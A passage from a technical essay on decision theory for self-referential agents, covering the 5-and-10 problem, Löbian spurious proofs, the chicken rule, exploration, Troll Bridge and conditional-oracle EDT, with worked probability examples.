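2. By assumption PA proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
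3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
4. PA therefore proves □L, and by step 2 it proves P.

### How the agent comes to take the 5

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10, including when it finds nothing. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. PA can reason as follows:

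1. Suppose □P.
2. The agent's search is long enough to find a proof of P.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
4. The world program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. Therefore □P → P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of this argument is correct, and the agent never believes anything false. Its mistake is to treat a true implication as information about what the 10 is worth. Searching longer doesn't help, because the agent would have taken the 10 if its search had been too short to find the proof. Under a reflective oracle, taking the 5 was one of two consistent outcomes, but for this agent it is the only one.

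### Which search orders fail

Searching for the shortest proofs first works in the plain problem, because PA has very short proofs that each bill pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the world program can be rewritten to return the same payoffs in a convoluted way. This lengthens the correct proofs, while a spurious proof can bypass the complicated code. They also doubt that a little uncertainty helps, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

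Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly which orders fail for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. For each action it goes through a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one for which the implication is provable. If PA hasn't refuted the action, only the true payoff has a proof. If PA has refuted it, every payoff does, and the agent keeps the one at the top of the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the top entry of each list. Applied to the two bills, with ties going to the 10, his criterion gives:

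| Top of the list for the 5 | Top of the list for the 10 | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Any | 5 | 10 |
| Any | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, if PA proved that the agent avoids the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and at least 5 for the 5, and so would avoid the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent avoids the 10. In the first row, a similar argument shows that PA proves the agent avoids the 5, so the agent chooses correctly but for a bad reason.

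The result in the third row depends on these particular payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only orders that guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are those in which every list begins with the best possible outcome. With such an order, if PA refuted an action, that action would appear to lead to the best possible outcome. The agent would then take a refuted action, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it never refutes an action of this agent.

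Soares and Fallenstein give an algorithm that builds in this order. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. With the two bills, it starts with the outcome of 10 dollars. PA could prove "A() = 5 → U() = 10" only by proving that the agent doesn't take the 5, but the agent would then take the 5. PA does prove "A() = 10 → U() = 10", so the agent takes the 10.

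The guarantee fails when the algorithm evaluates some other program. Suppose High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program under evaluation always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The algorithm may therefore recommend Med as the best choice. This recommendation doesn't contradict the proof that the program doesn't return Med, because the program returns Low whatever the algorithm recommends.

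### Taking any action one can prove one won't take

Instead of arranging the search order, one can add the safeguard as a separate step. Vladimir Nesov proposed this rule, and Slepnev published it in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent asks what follows from its algorithm producing a given output. The agent can ask whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a statement. It proceeds in three steps:

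1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a u for which S proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Its effect follows from two short lemmas, which the post proves for Newcomb's problem but which also hold for the two bills. First, S proves that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10, because both facts can be read off the world program. Second, S proves no other payoffs for these actions. If it also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0, it would have two incompatible payoffs for the same action, so it would prove A() ≠ 10. The agent would then take the 10 in the first step, which would make S unsound.

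In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls A twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. S proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be given the locations of its copies, since it finds them through the proofs.

The rule prevents the agent from proving in S what it will do, although anyone who trusts S can see that it takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that sabotages its self-knowledge, and does not know whether such an agent would delete the rule from its code if it could.

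The agent also needs a provable payoff for every action. If the 10 may be counterfeit, S proves neither that it pays 10 nor that it pays nothing, and the agent has no answer. Handling that case requires probabilities, and the natural probabilistic version of the rule is to take any action whose probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal. An infinitesimal probability makes the ratio defined but, as with the counterfeit bill earlier, doesn't by itself determine its value.

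### One solution instead of several

Provability logic studies statements built from □ and the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved its fixed-point theorem. Let F(p) be a formula in which the variable p occurs only inside □. Then there is a sentence B without p for which the logic proves

B ↔ F(B)

and any other solution is provably equivalent to B.

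Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose B and C are both solutions. If PA proves that B and C are equivalent, then □B and □C have the same truth value, and so do F(B) and F(C), since p occurs only inside □. So B and C are equivalent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if B ↔ C is provable, then B ↔ C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves B ↔ C.

*A primer on provability logic* adds that the result covers several formulas that refer to one another, and that the solution stays unique among all sentences of arithmetic. A group of proof-based agents whose decisions fit this form therefore has exactly one consistent pattern of behaviour, whereas a game between agents with a reflective oracle can have many.

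Reflective oracles and provability logic differ most clearly on the echo program. A reflective oracle could answer the program's query with 0, 1/2 or 1. In provability logic, the program corresponds to a sentence equivalent to its own provability, p ↔ □p, and by Löb's theorem the only solution is a provable truth.

If its search is unlimited, Demski and Garrabrant's agent reduces to this sentence. Let F now mean "the agent takes the 5". The sentence P in the derivation is equivalent to F, because the 5 always pays 5, and "if the agent takes the 10 it gets 0" holds only if the agent doesn't take the 10. The other sentences whose proofs would make the agent take the 5 are contradictions. So the agent takes the 5 exactly when PA proves that it does, which is F ↔ □F, and the only solution is that it takes the 5.

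If the agent uses the chicken rule and checks the 5 first, the equation becomes F ↔ □¬F. Its only solution is F ↔ □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so the agent takes the 5 exactly if PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the agent won't take the 5.

Having a unique solution only moves the choice between equilibria into the programs' code. Suppose each of the two friends goes to the bad café if PA proves that the other will, and to the good one otherwise. The only solution is that both go to the bad café. If we swap the cafés in their code, both go to the good one. With a reflective oracle, the choice between equilibria depends on the oracle, whereas here it depends on which action a program takes if it finds a proof and which it takes by default.

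### Exploring at a fixed rate

Exploration means taking each action with some small probability whatever its estimated value. Suppose that with probability 0.01 the agent tosses a fair coin to choose a bill, and otherwise takes the bill it values more. It then takes each bill with probability at least 0.005. On the scale where the 10 is worth 1 and the 5 is worth 0.5:

| | If it usually takes the 5 | If it usually takes the 10 |
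|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the 10 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Value of the 10 | 0.005 / 0.005 = 1 | 0.995 / 0.995 = 1 |
| Value of the 5 | 0.4975 / 0.995 = 0.5 | 0.0025 / 0.005 = 0.5 |
| Average utility | 0.5025 | 0.9975 |
| Consistent with its values? | No | Yes |

Only one fixed point remains, and the agent takes the 10 in 99.5% of cases. If the coin is independent of the bill, exploration also works with the 1% risk of a counterfeit, where the proof-based agent had no answer.

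Exploration lowers expected utility by 0.0025, or two and a half cents. This loss grows with the harm an action can do. If one of two options loses a million dollars and the other loses nothing, the same rate of exploration costs 5,000 dollars on average.

*Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, connects the chicken rule to exploration through small changes. The chicken rule has an agent take any action it proves it won't take. One variant has it take any action it assigns probability zero, and another any action it assigns a probability below some ε. In the last variant, the agent's beliefs act as a source of randomness, and replacing them with a coin gives ordinary exploration.

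### When only a fault leads to the action

Hardware faults can give every action a positive probability, but they don't replace deliberate exploration, because the agent then evaluates an unlikely action on the assumption that it is damaged. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent therefore reasons that if it takes this action, it must have been damaged and would pay a significant sum for a reset. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem with two paths. The agent almost always goes left because it expects that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane.

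Put this into the 5-and-10 problem. With probability one in a million, a fault makes the agent take the 10 and also ruins the payoff, so that it ends up with 0. Otherwise it takes the 5. Every probability is positive and the ratio formula gives

value of the 10 = (0.000001 × 0) / 0.000001 = 0

so the agent goes on taking the 5. An agent that usually takes the 10 values it at about 0.999999, because faults account for almost none of the times it does so. Both choices are self-confirming. The bad one has also lost the fragility it had in the plain problem, where any doubt at all would have removed it.

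Now let the agent explore. Let e be the probability that exploration leads an undamaged agent to take the 10. If it otherwise takes the 5, the value of the 10 is

e / (e + 0.000001)

| Probability e of taking the 10 by exploration | Value of the 10 | Bill the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.00001 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 0.9998 | 10 |

Exploration has to be more common than the fault, and much more common if the fault does more damage. Suppose a faulty agent loses the bill and also causes harm worth −1,000. The value of the 10 is then (e − 0.001) / (e + 0.000001), which exceeds 0.5 only if the exploration rate e is above about 0.002. At e = 0.005 the value is about 0.8 and the agent switches to the 10, but at e = 0.001 it is 0 and the agent stays with the 5. An agent can't choose a safe exploration rate without some idea of how often it malfunctions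 and how bad the results are.

### Exploration and other agents' predictions

An exploring agent learns the consequences of actions it takes at random, which can differ from the consequences of taking those actions as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so stealing looks profitable when the agent tries it through exploration. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a policy.

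Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor can predict the agent's usual choice but not when it will explore. An agent that usually takes one box still finds the million when exploration makes it take both, so it switches to two-boxing. The earlier rule based on limits removed the one-boxing fixed point for the same reason.

In Troll Bridge, another agent punishes exploration itself. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and wading through a stream is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the troll counts exploration as one. With the same exploration rate of 0.01, an agent that usually wades crosses only when exploring, so it values crossing at −10 and goes on wading. An agent that usually crosses does so deliberately with probability 0.99 and by exploration with probability 0.005, so it values crossing at

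(0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10) / 0.995 ≈ 9.9

and goes on crossing. There are again two fixed points, and exploration can't remove the bad one because it generates the misleading evidence. The post concedes that a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs, can get across if it starts out optimistic enough.

Agents that do reason about proofs lose the good fixed point. Consider an EDT agent that gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional value, wading in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason:

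1. Suppose □Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. If the agent gave crossing a positive probability, it valued crossing at −10, since its probabilities respect proofs. It would have waded instead.
3. So it gave crossing probability zero, and crossed for that reason.
4. The troll therefore blew up the bridge, and the payoff was −10.
5. Therefore □Q → Q.

By Löb's theorem PA proves Q, so the agent values crossing at −10 and wades. Even if the explosion were worth only −0.000001, the agent would give up 10 to avoid it, however unlikely it thought the explosion was. A similar proof works when the agent explores and the troll punishes exploration too. The post also describes an agent that learns to estimate the probabilities of mathematical statements. It claims, without giving the proof, that this agent may cross safely many times before it finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing.

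A commenter on the post found the reasoning sane when put another way. If a proof-based agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. The reply compares this to chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before dismissing it as insane. Otherwise the player might reject a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player rejects it. I find this persuasive as a criticism of the agent's reasoning, but it does not supply a better rule. Without the chicken rule, the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem come back, and those are far more common than situations involving a troll.

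### An agent that knows whether it is exploring

Exploration also fails if the agent can tell when it is exploring. Suppose the agent learns before it chooses that the coin won't determine its action this time. Given that information, its probability of taking the 10 may be exactly zero, even though its overall probability of taking the 10 is positive.

A design from 2018 addresses this with a reflective oracle, which gives the agent an accurate prior over everything in the problem, including its own behaviour. The agent then receives a signal that encodes two independent facts: the state of the world and whether exploration will choose its action.

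Suppose the 10 is equally likely to be genuine or counterfeit, and the agent receives a signal that means "genuine, free choice". If the agent conditioned on the whole signal, it could be dividing by zero. Instead, it uses the signal only to infer that the bill is genuine, then conditions on the bill being genuine and on taking the 10. Exploration sometimes produces that combination, so the agent assigns the 10 its correct value of 1.

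The agent isn't told how to decode the signals. It can work out from the prior which ones announce exploration, but it doesn't know which "free choice" signal belongs with which "exploring" signal. It might pair the "free choice" signal for a genuine bill with the "exploring" signal for a counterfeit, and so value the 10 at 0 when it should take it. The agent therefore considers every possible pairing and picks the one with the highest expected utility according to its prior. A pairing that undervalues good actions tends to have lower expected utility. If a pairing overvalues an action, the agent takes that action more often, and the accurate prior includes the poor results.

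If the exploration rate is ε and utilities are at most u in size, the agent's estimate of the value of the action it takes is within 4u√ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − √ε. At ε = 0.0001 and u = 1, the estimate is within 0.04 at least 99% of the time. For small ε, the agent therefore gets close to the best average utility available to it. This framework doesn't cover Troll Bridge, because it lets payoffs depend only on the action and the state, not on why the agent acted. If the framework were extended to include the troll, the agent would avoid crossing.

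### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Another approach keeps the conditional values but limits the damage when they are unreliable. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) applies it to asymptotic decision theory (ADT), in which an agent chooses among hypotheses about how its choice affects the world. Each hypothesis yields two estimates of an action's value. The agent gets one by plugging the action into the hypothesis directly, which resembles an intervention, and the other by plugging in its whole program and conditioning on its taking the action, as EDT does.

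The conditional estimate is usually better, but it is open to manipulation when the action is improbable. In the post's example, the agent's probabilities come from a market of traders. A rich trader bets that a certain choice will turn out badly if the agent makes it. The price falls, so the agent avoids the choice and the bet is called off. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet indefinitely.

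The proposed filter accepts a hypothesis only if

P(choice) × (plugged-in value − conditional value) ≈ 0

In the example of the two bills and the one-in-a-million fault, the plugged-in value of the 10 is 1 and its conditional value is 0. The difference times the probability of taking the 10 is only 0.000001, so the hypothesis passes the test. The agent uses the plugged-in value and takes the 10. Another hypothesis might give the 5 a plugged-in value of 3, leading the agent to take the 5 half the time. The conditional value of the 5 is 0.5, so the product is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the agent discards the hypothesis.

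The agent thus treats an untested action favorably until it has taken the action often enough for the conditional value to be reliable. The post proves that with finitely many hypotheses, the agent's average shortfall against the best response to the true one tends to zero. The proof mainly requires that the true hypothesis pass the filters, which the author considers the hardest part to guarantee. The value that keeps the agent from dismissing the 10 also comes from plugging in an action, so the filter helps EDT by using a causal estimate. If the conditional and causal estimates differ for an action the agent often takes, as they can in Newcomb's problem, the filter rejects the hypothesis, which is why the title includes the condition that EDT equals CDT.

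### Exploration in a single choice

Some researchers regard exploration as a hack, arguing that a good decision shouldn't depend on the chance that the agent acts at random. In their view, an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already uncertain what it will do, because it could still find a good argument for any option, and a proper theory would use that uncertainty.

The usual reply comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. Nearly all good methods sometimes try a machine that looks worse, since a gambler who never did so might never correct a low estimate. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, and another pays either 1 every time or nothing every time. Over 1,000 rounds, testing the unknown machine once costs at most 0.5 and can gain 500.

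But this defends exploration only where there are later rounds. An agent that chooses once between two bills has no later choice to improve, and it already knows what both bills are worth. Exploration helps it only by keeping the denominator above zero. I think the objection is right about this case, though two and a half cents is a small price for avoiding a five-dollar mistake. The agent may not have to pay it, since in the plain 5-and-10 problem we can let the exploration rate shrink to zero and keep the conditional values.

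## Conditional oracles: defining conditionals by limits

An agent can keep its conditional values without exploring if it takes them from beliefs slightly different from its own and then lets the difference shrink to zero. Taylor uses this idea in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* to build conditional-oracle evidential decision theory (COEDT). The agent never deliberately acts at random, and the small probabilities occur only in the definition of a correct oracle.

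### An oracle that compares two conditional probabilities

Start with a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. They may toss coins, and they may query a conditional oracle about programs in the same set. A query names four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and asks which of these is larger:

P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) or P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1)

The oracle is a table with one answer for each query, 1 if the left side is larger and 0 if the right side is. The randomness comes from a distribution Q over tables. One draw from Q fixes the table that all the programs use, and the probabilities in the queries are probabilities under Q.

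For the 5-and-10 problem the set needs three programs: the world program W, the agent A, and a program B that returns 1 − A(). Let A() = 1 mean taking the 10. W returns 1 if the agent takes the 10 and tosses a fair coin if it takes the 5, so its chance of returning 1 is the utility. (Taylor's own version gives the 5 a utility of 0, which doesn't affect the result.) The agent is again a single query:

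A() = O(W, A, W, B)

The agent's query is whether W is more likely to return 1 given that the agent takes the 10 or given that it takes the 5. With three programs, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible queries and therefore 2⁸¹ possible tables of answers, but only one of the 81 answers affects what the agent does.

Because everyone uses the same table, a predictor in Newcomb's problem that runs the agent's program gets the same answer as the agent.

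### Leading to, weakly and strictly

Taylor says that Q weakly leads to another distribution Q′ if tables drawn from Q′ give correct answers about Q. Writing P_Q for probabilities under Q, the requirement for every query is:

If P_Q(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P_Q(n₂ = 1) > P_Q(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P_Q(n₁ = 1), then O(m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂) = 1 with certainty under Q′.

If the left side is smaller than the right, then O(m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂) = 0 with certainty under Q′.

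As in the earlier comparison of products, the oracle may give any answer if n₁ or n₂ never returns 1, so the agent can still take the 5 under a distribution that weakly leads to itself.

The stricter relation uses fully mixed distributions, which give every table positive probability. Under such a distribution, any program that returns 1 for at least one table has a positive probability of returning 1. Taylor collects all pairs (Q, Q′) in which Q is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′, then adds the limits of those pairs. In mathematical terms, this is the closure of the graph. A pair (Q, Q′) belongs to the closure if there are two sequences such that

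- Q₁, Q₂, … are all fully mixed and converge to Q,
- Q₁′, Q₂′, … converge to Q′,
- each Qₖ weakly leads to Qₖ′.

For a fully mixed Q, the closure permits the same corrections as before, because the graph of the weak relation was already closed. For other distributions, the closure can only remove corrections.

Finally, Taylor adds every weighted average of permitted corrections to form their convex hull. Q *leads to* Q′ if Q′ is in the hull at Q, and Q is reflective if it leads to itself.

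Taylor had not determined whether the corrections already form a convex set without this last step. A small example shows that they need not. Suppose n never returns 1 under Q, but distributions near Q can give m any probability c of returning 1 given that n does. One query is whether c is above 0.3, and another is whether it is above 0.6.

| Value of c in the nearby distribution | Answer about 0.3 | Answer about 0.6 |
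|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | No | No |
| Exactly 0.3 | Either | No |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Exactly 0.6 | Yes | Either |
| Above 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

The answer pairs "no, no" and "yes, yes" are both permitted, but an equal mixture of them isn't, because no value of c leaves both answers unconstrained. The convex hull adds that mixture, whose two parts come from different sequences of nearby distributions. A reflective distribution therefore need not be the limit of a single consistent account of what happens when n returns 1.

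### Why a reflective distribution exists

The proof again uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so the map from Q to the distributions Q leads to must have non-empty, convex values and a closed graph. The proof is easier here than for reflective oracles because there are finitely many tables, so the distributions form a compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space.

Every Q weakly leads to some distribution, because the answer to each query must be 1, must be 0, or can be either, and a distribution that draws the answers independently can satisfy all these requirements together.

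For the closure, take any Q and mix in a little of a fully mixed distribution R:

Qₖ = (1 − 1/k) × Q + (1/k) × R

Let Qₖ be a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to Q. For each k, let Qₖ′ be a distribution that Qₖ weakly leads to. The sequence Qₖ′ may not converge, but it lies in a compact set, so some subsequence converges. The limit of that subsequence is a permitted correction for Q.

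Taking the convex hull makes the values convex, but we still have to check that the graph stays closed. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a convex hull in a d-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the original set. Each term in a convergent sequence of averages therefore needs at most d + 1 points and weights. Along some subsequence, all these points and weights converge, and the limit of the averages is the average of the limit points under the limit weights. Kakutani's theorem then gives a Q that leads to itself.

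Taylor also proves that if one distribution leads to another, it also weakly leads to it. The weak relation has a closed graph and convex values, so taking limits and averaging cannot produce pairs outside it. A reflective distribution therefore gives correct answers whenever the conditional probabilities are defined in the ordinary way, and the limits affect only the undefined cases.

### The 5-and-10 problem again

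Let x be the probability that the agent takes the 10 under Q. If Q is fully mixed, x is strictly between 0 and 1, where the comparison of products always favours the 10, so the oracle must answer 1. The graph of corrections over fully mixed distributions is a horizontal line at height 1 without its endpoints. The closure adds only those endpoints, at x = 0 and x = 1. It does not restore the vertical segments there, where any answer was allowed. Averaging adds no further corrections, since the only value to average is 1. The correction is therefore 1 for every x, including 0, so the agent takes the 10 with certainty under every reflective distribution.

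The argument covers any single choice between two actions in which the oracle affects the payoff only through the agent's own answer. Each action then has the same value at every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the better action has the higher value in every limit. This holds even if the world program tosses ordinary coins. If the 10 has a 1% risk of being counterfeit, the coin that decides whether it is genuine is independent of the table, so the 10 is worth 0.99 in every nearby distribution. COEDT varies only the oracle's answers, so no limit can link taking the 10 to its being counterfeit. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program also meets the condition, and the agent takes one box.

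### What the nearby distributions justify

Taylor interprets ordinary EDT as accepting any equilibrium between beliefs and behaviour, and COEDT as looking for a "not-extremely-unstable equilibrium", one with near-equilibria arbitrarily close to it. The difference between the two bills appears in the gap between what the agent believes it will do and what those beliefs make it do.

| Believed probability of taking the 10 | Resulting probability | Gap |
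|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 |

The gap shrinks to zero as the belief approaches certainty of taking the 10, and grows to 1 as it approaches certainty of taking the 5. Under the weak relation, however, the gap could be zero when the probability of taking the 10 is exactly zero.

This condition is weaker than stability in dynamical systems, where a process that starts near an equilibrium stays near it or returns. The liar program, rewritten for a conditional oracle, still has its unstable fixed point at one half, and COEDT allows it because the conditional probabilities there are already defined without taking a limit.

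Taylor compares COEDT with older ways to get the 10. These evaluate the other action by using an intervention, exploration or, with the chicken rule, models of arithmetic in which a false statement holds. To the extent that COEDT does anything similar, it considers a world where the distribution over oracles is very close to the actual one but not reflective, and where the agent takes the worse action with a tiny probability.

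One can think of this as learning from an endless series of agents that explore less and less. None of them is a COEDT agent, since each makes mistakes that a COEDT agent never makes. In a comment on the same post, Taylor acknowledges that the nearby oracles aren't reflective and that this causes problems. With two bills this is harmless, because taking the 10 pays the same however the agent came to take it, but it is not harmless when the payoff depends on a further choice.

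### Three actions as a chain of two-way choices

A conditional oracle can return only one of two answers, so Taylor handles more than two actions with a chain of programs. Each program before the last either takes one action or passes control to the next, and the last chooses between the two remaining actions. With three actions, two programs are enough, here called Early and Late. Each queries the oracle about whether the world program is more likely to return 1 given that the querying program outputs 1 or given that it outputs 0.

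Chains like this can fail in ordinary game theory. Suppose there are bills of 5, 10 and 15 dollars, with utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Early either takes the 10 or passes. If Early passes, Late chooses between the 5 and the 15. If Early expects Late to take the 5, it takes the 10. Late then never acts, so it loses nothing by being disposed to take the 5, and Early's expectation is never tested.

Late has a reason to choose well under a fully mixed distribution, because Early passes with some positive probability and the 15 then has a higher payoff than the 5. When Early doesn't pass, the payoff is 1/2 whatever Late would have done. Choosing the 15 is therefore worth more than 1/2 to Late in every fully mixed distribution, and choosing the 5 is worth less, so Late must choose the 15 with certainty. Taylor's argument then implies that passing is worth 1 and taking the 10 is worth 1/2, so Early passes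 and the agent gets the 15.

The step about Late is sound, but the step about Early isn't. The probability that Late chooses the 15 approaches 1 as the distributions approach the limit. But Early needs the probability that Late chooses the 15 *given that Early passes*. If Early is very unlikely to pass, Late can choose well almost always and still choose badly in most of the cases where Early passes.

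### Irrational threats

Taylor found the problem after publishing the proof, and a comment on the post gives a two-step chain as a counterexample. Early either takes a payoff of 0 or passes to Late, who takes either 1/2 or 1. Early should pass and Late should take 1, but Early passing and Late taking 1/2 is also an equilibrium.

The nearby distribution below, where ε is a small positive number, shows how this can happen. The table includes Late's answer even when Early doesn't pass, so all four combinations have a probability.

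| Early | Late | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 1/2 |
| Passes | 1 | ε² | 1 |
| Takes 0 | 1/2 | ε² | 0 |
| Takes 0 | 1 | ε | 0 |

Late answers 1 with probability ε + ε². In most of those cases Early has taken 0, so the value of Late's answering 1 is

(ε² × 1 + ε × 0) / (ε² + ε) = ε / (1 + ε)

which approaches 0 as ε shrinks. The value of Late's answering 1/2 is

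(1 − ε − 2ε²) × 0.5 / (1 − ε − ε²)

which approaches 1/2. Late must therefore answer 1/2. For Early, taking 0 is worth 0 and passing is worth about 1/2, so Early must pass.

At ε = 0.01, answering 1 has a value of about 0.0099 for Late, and answering 1/2 has a value of about 0.49995. Every distribution in the sequence thus leads to certainty that Early passes and Late takes 1/2. The sequence also converges to that certainty, so the certainty is reflective.

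The bad equilibrium can survive even if the association between the two errors is weaker. Let r be the limiting probability that Early takes 0 given that Late answers 1. The value of answering 1 is then 1 − r, so the equilibrium survives whenever r is at least 1/2.

Taylor says that "irrational threats" can matter to COEDT even though they have probability zero. In the nearby distributions, Early takes 0 when Late chooses 1, in effect punishing Late. Carrying out this punishment would make no sense because Early and Late have the same payoff, so Early also gets the worst one available. Early also acts first, so it can't respond to Late's choice. The two answers only appear together in the same unlikely tables, but under EDT such an association is still a reason to avoid an action.

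The oracle would also output "pass" for Early in each of these nearby distributions. The punishment occurs only because a fully mixed distribution includes tables with wrong answers, and the definition doesn't limit how those wrong answers are correlated.

The argument about the 15 dollar bill fails under the same probabilities. Suppose Early takes the 10 and Late chooses the 15 with probability 1 − ε − 2ε², Early passes and Late chooses the 5 with probability ε, and each of the other two combinations has probability ε². Passing is worth ε/(1 + ε), so Early takes the 10, while Late still prefers the 15. Certainty that Early takes the 10 and Late would choose the 15 is therefore reflective, and the agent ends up with the 10.

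Wyeth's example of the islander who could swim to a better island has these payoffs. Under a reflective distribution, the islander can give probability 1 to the answer that it would swim and still stay ashore, because it drowns in nearly all the unlikely tables in which it jumps.

Only one order of the three bills avoids the problem. If Early decides whether to take the 15, taking it is worth 1 and passing is worth at most 1/2 under any distribution, so Early takes it. But to put the best action first, the designer must already know what the agent should do.

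### Possible repairs

Taylor suggests queries with more than two answers. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* already uses queries of this type. A query there consists of a list of functions, each of which gives every possible oracle a number, and a correct answer is the position of any function with the highest expected value. A commenter on Taylor's post proposes a similar form for the conditional oracle. The query would supply the two programs m and n with an action a as their input, and the oracle would return an action that maximises

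P(m(a) = 1 | n(a) = 1)

With the three bills, n(a) would check whether the agent takes bill a, and m(a) would be the world program. The three conditional values are exactly 0, 1/2 and 1 in every fully mixed distribution, so the oracle must return the 15. There is no longer a separate Late whose errors could be associated with Early's.

This solves the problem for one choice among many actions, but not for two choices made at different times. An islander that decides in the morning whether to jump and in the afternoon how hard to swim still makes two queries. It could choose a whole plan with one query in the morning, but would then have to follow it in the afternoon without querying again. Taylor therefore calls the failure serious for sequential decisions and for games in which all players have the same payoff.

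Another approach restricts the errors themselves. In 2015, the *MIRIx Stanford report* proposed adding a little noise to each call to a reflective oracle and then letting the noise shrink to zero. One could borrow this idea and allow only nearby distributions in which the answers to different queries are independent. Kakutani's theorem still applies, now to the list of separate answer probabilities. In Taylor's chain, Early's probability of passing approaches 1 whatever Late answers, so the value of Late's answering 1 approaches 1 and the bad equilibrium disappears. The islander jumps for the same reason.

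Independence has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to take one box, instead of running the agent's program, its query differs from the agent's. With independent errors, the prediction is then no evidence about the agent's choice, and two-boxing is the only equilibrium. Taylor's definition also allows one-boxing here, because nearby distributions may correlate two-boxing with a prediction of two-boxing. However, the same freedom in choosing nearby distributions also produces the irrational threats.

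### Limits of COEDT and open questions

COEDT ensures that every action the agent could output has a conditional value, but that value may describe strange behaviour. The agent conditions on a very rare event, and a nearly correct distribution can allow almost any behaviour within such an event. This is not a problem for a single choice if the oracle influences the payoff only through that choice. If the payoff also depends on other oracle answers, the conditional value depends on those answers in the unlikely tables that the agent conditions on.

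This partly answers Taylor's question about which optimality results hold for a single agent. In the simple case above, COEDT always chooses the best action. In a chain of choices, it can get a payoff of 1/2 when 1 is available, so it cannot guarantee the best outcome in general unless its definition changes. Taylor also asked about several agents with a common payoff, and the same example rules out a general guarantee for them. For games in general, later work has described the equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability, but those at the boundary are harder to characterise.

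Taylor also asked whether the set of reflective distributions is convex. It isn't in general, and the echo program is a counterexample, as it was for ordinary reflective oracles. The version for conditional oracles compares the program's chance of returning 1 with a fair coin's, using a condition that always holds. The chain is another counterexample. Late may take 1/2 with certainty or 1 with certainty, but if it sometimes takes each while Early passes, its conditional values are the true ones and it must take 1. The earlier reflective distributions over oracles avoided this failure of convexity by excluding queries that depend on the distribution of their own answers, but an EDT agent's query has to depend on its own answer.

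The construction covers only finite sets of programs that always halt. Taylor asks whether reflective distributions exist for infinite sets, as reflective oracles do. The definition would need to change, since infinitely many queries allow uncountably many tables, and no distribution can give each of them positive probability. It could instead require every finite pattern of answers to have positive probability.

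The limits also provide no new evidence about the world. Suppose an agent thinks that doors of a certain shade of red may hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and that it can find out only by opening one. COEDT assigns a definite value to opening a door based on these beliefs, and the agent may sensibly leave every red door shut. If there are no monsters, it never finds out. An agent that explored at a fixed rate would eventually either learn that there are none or destroy the universe.

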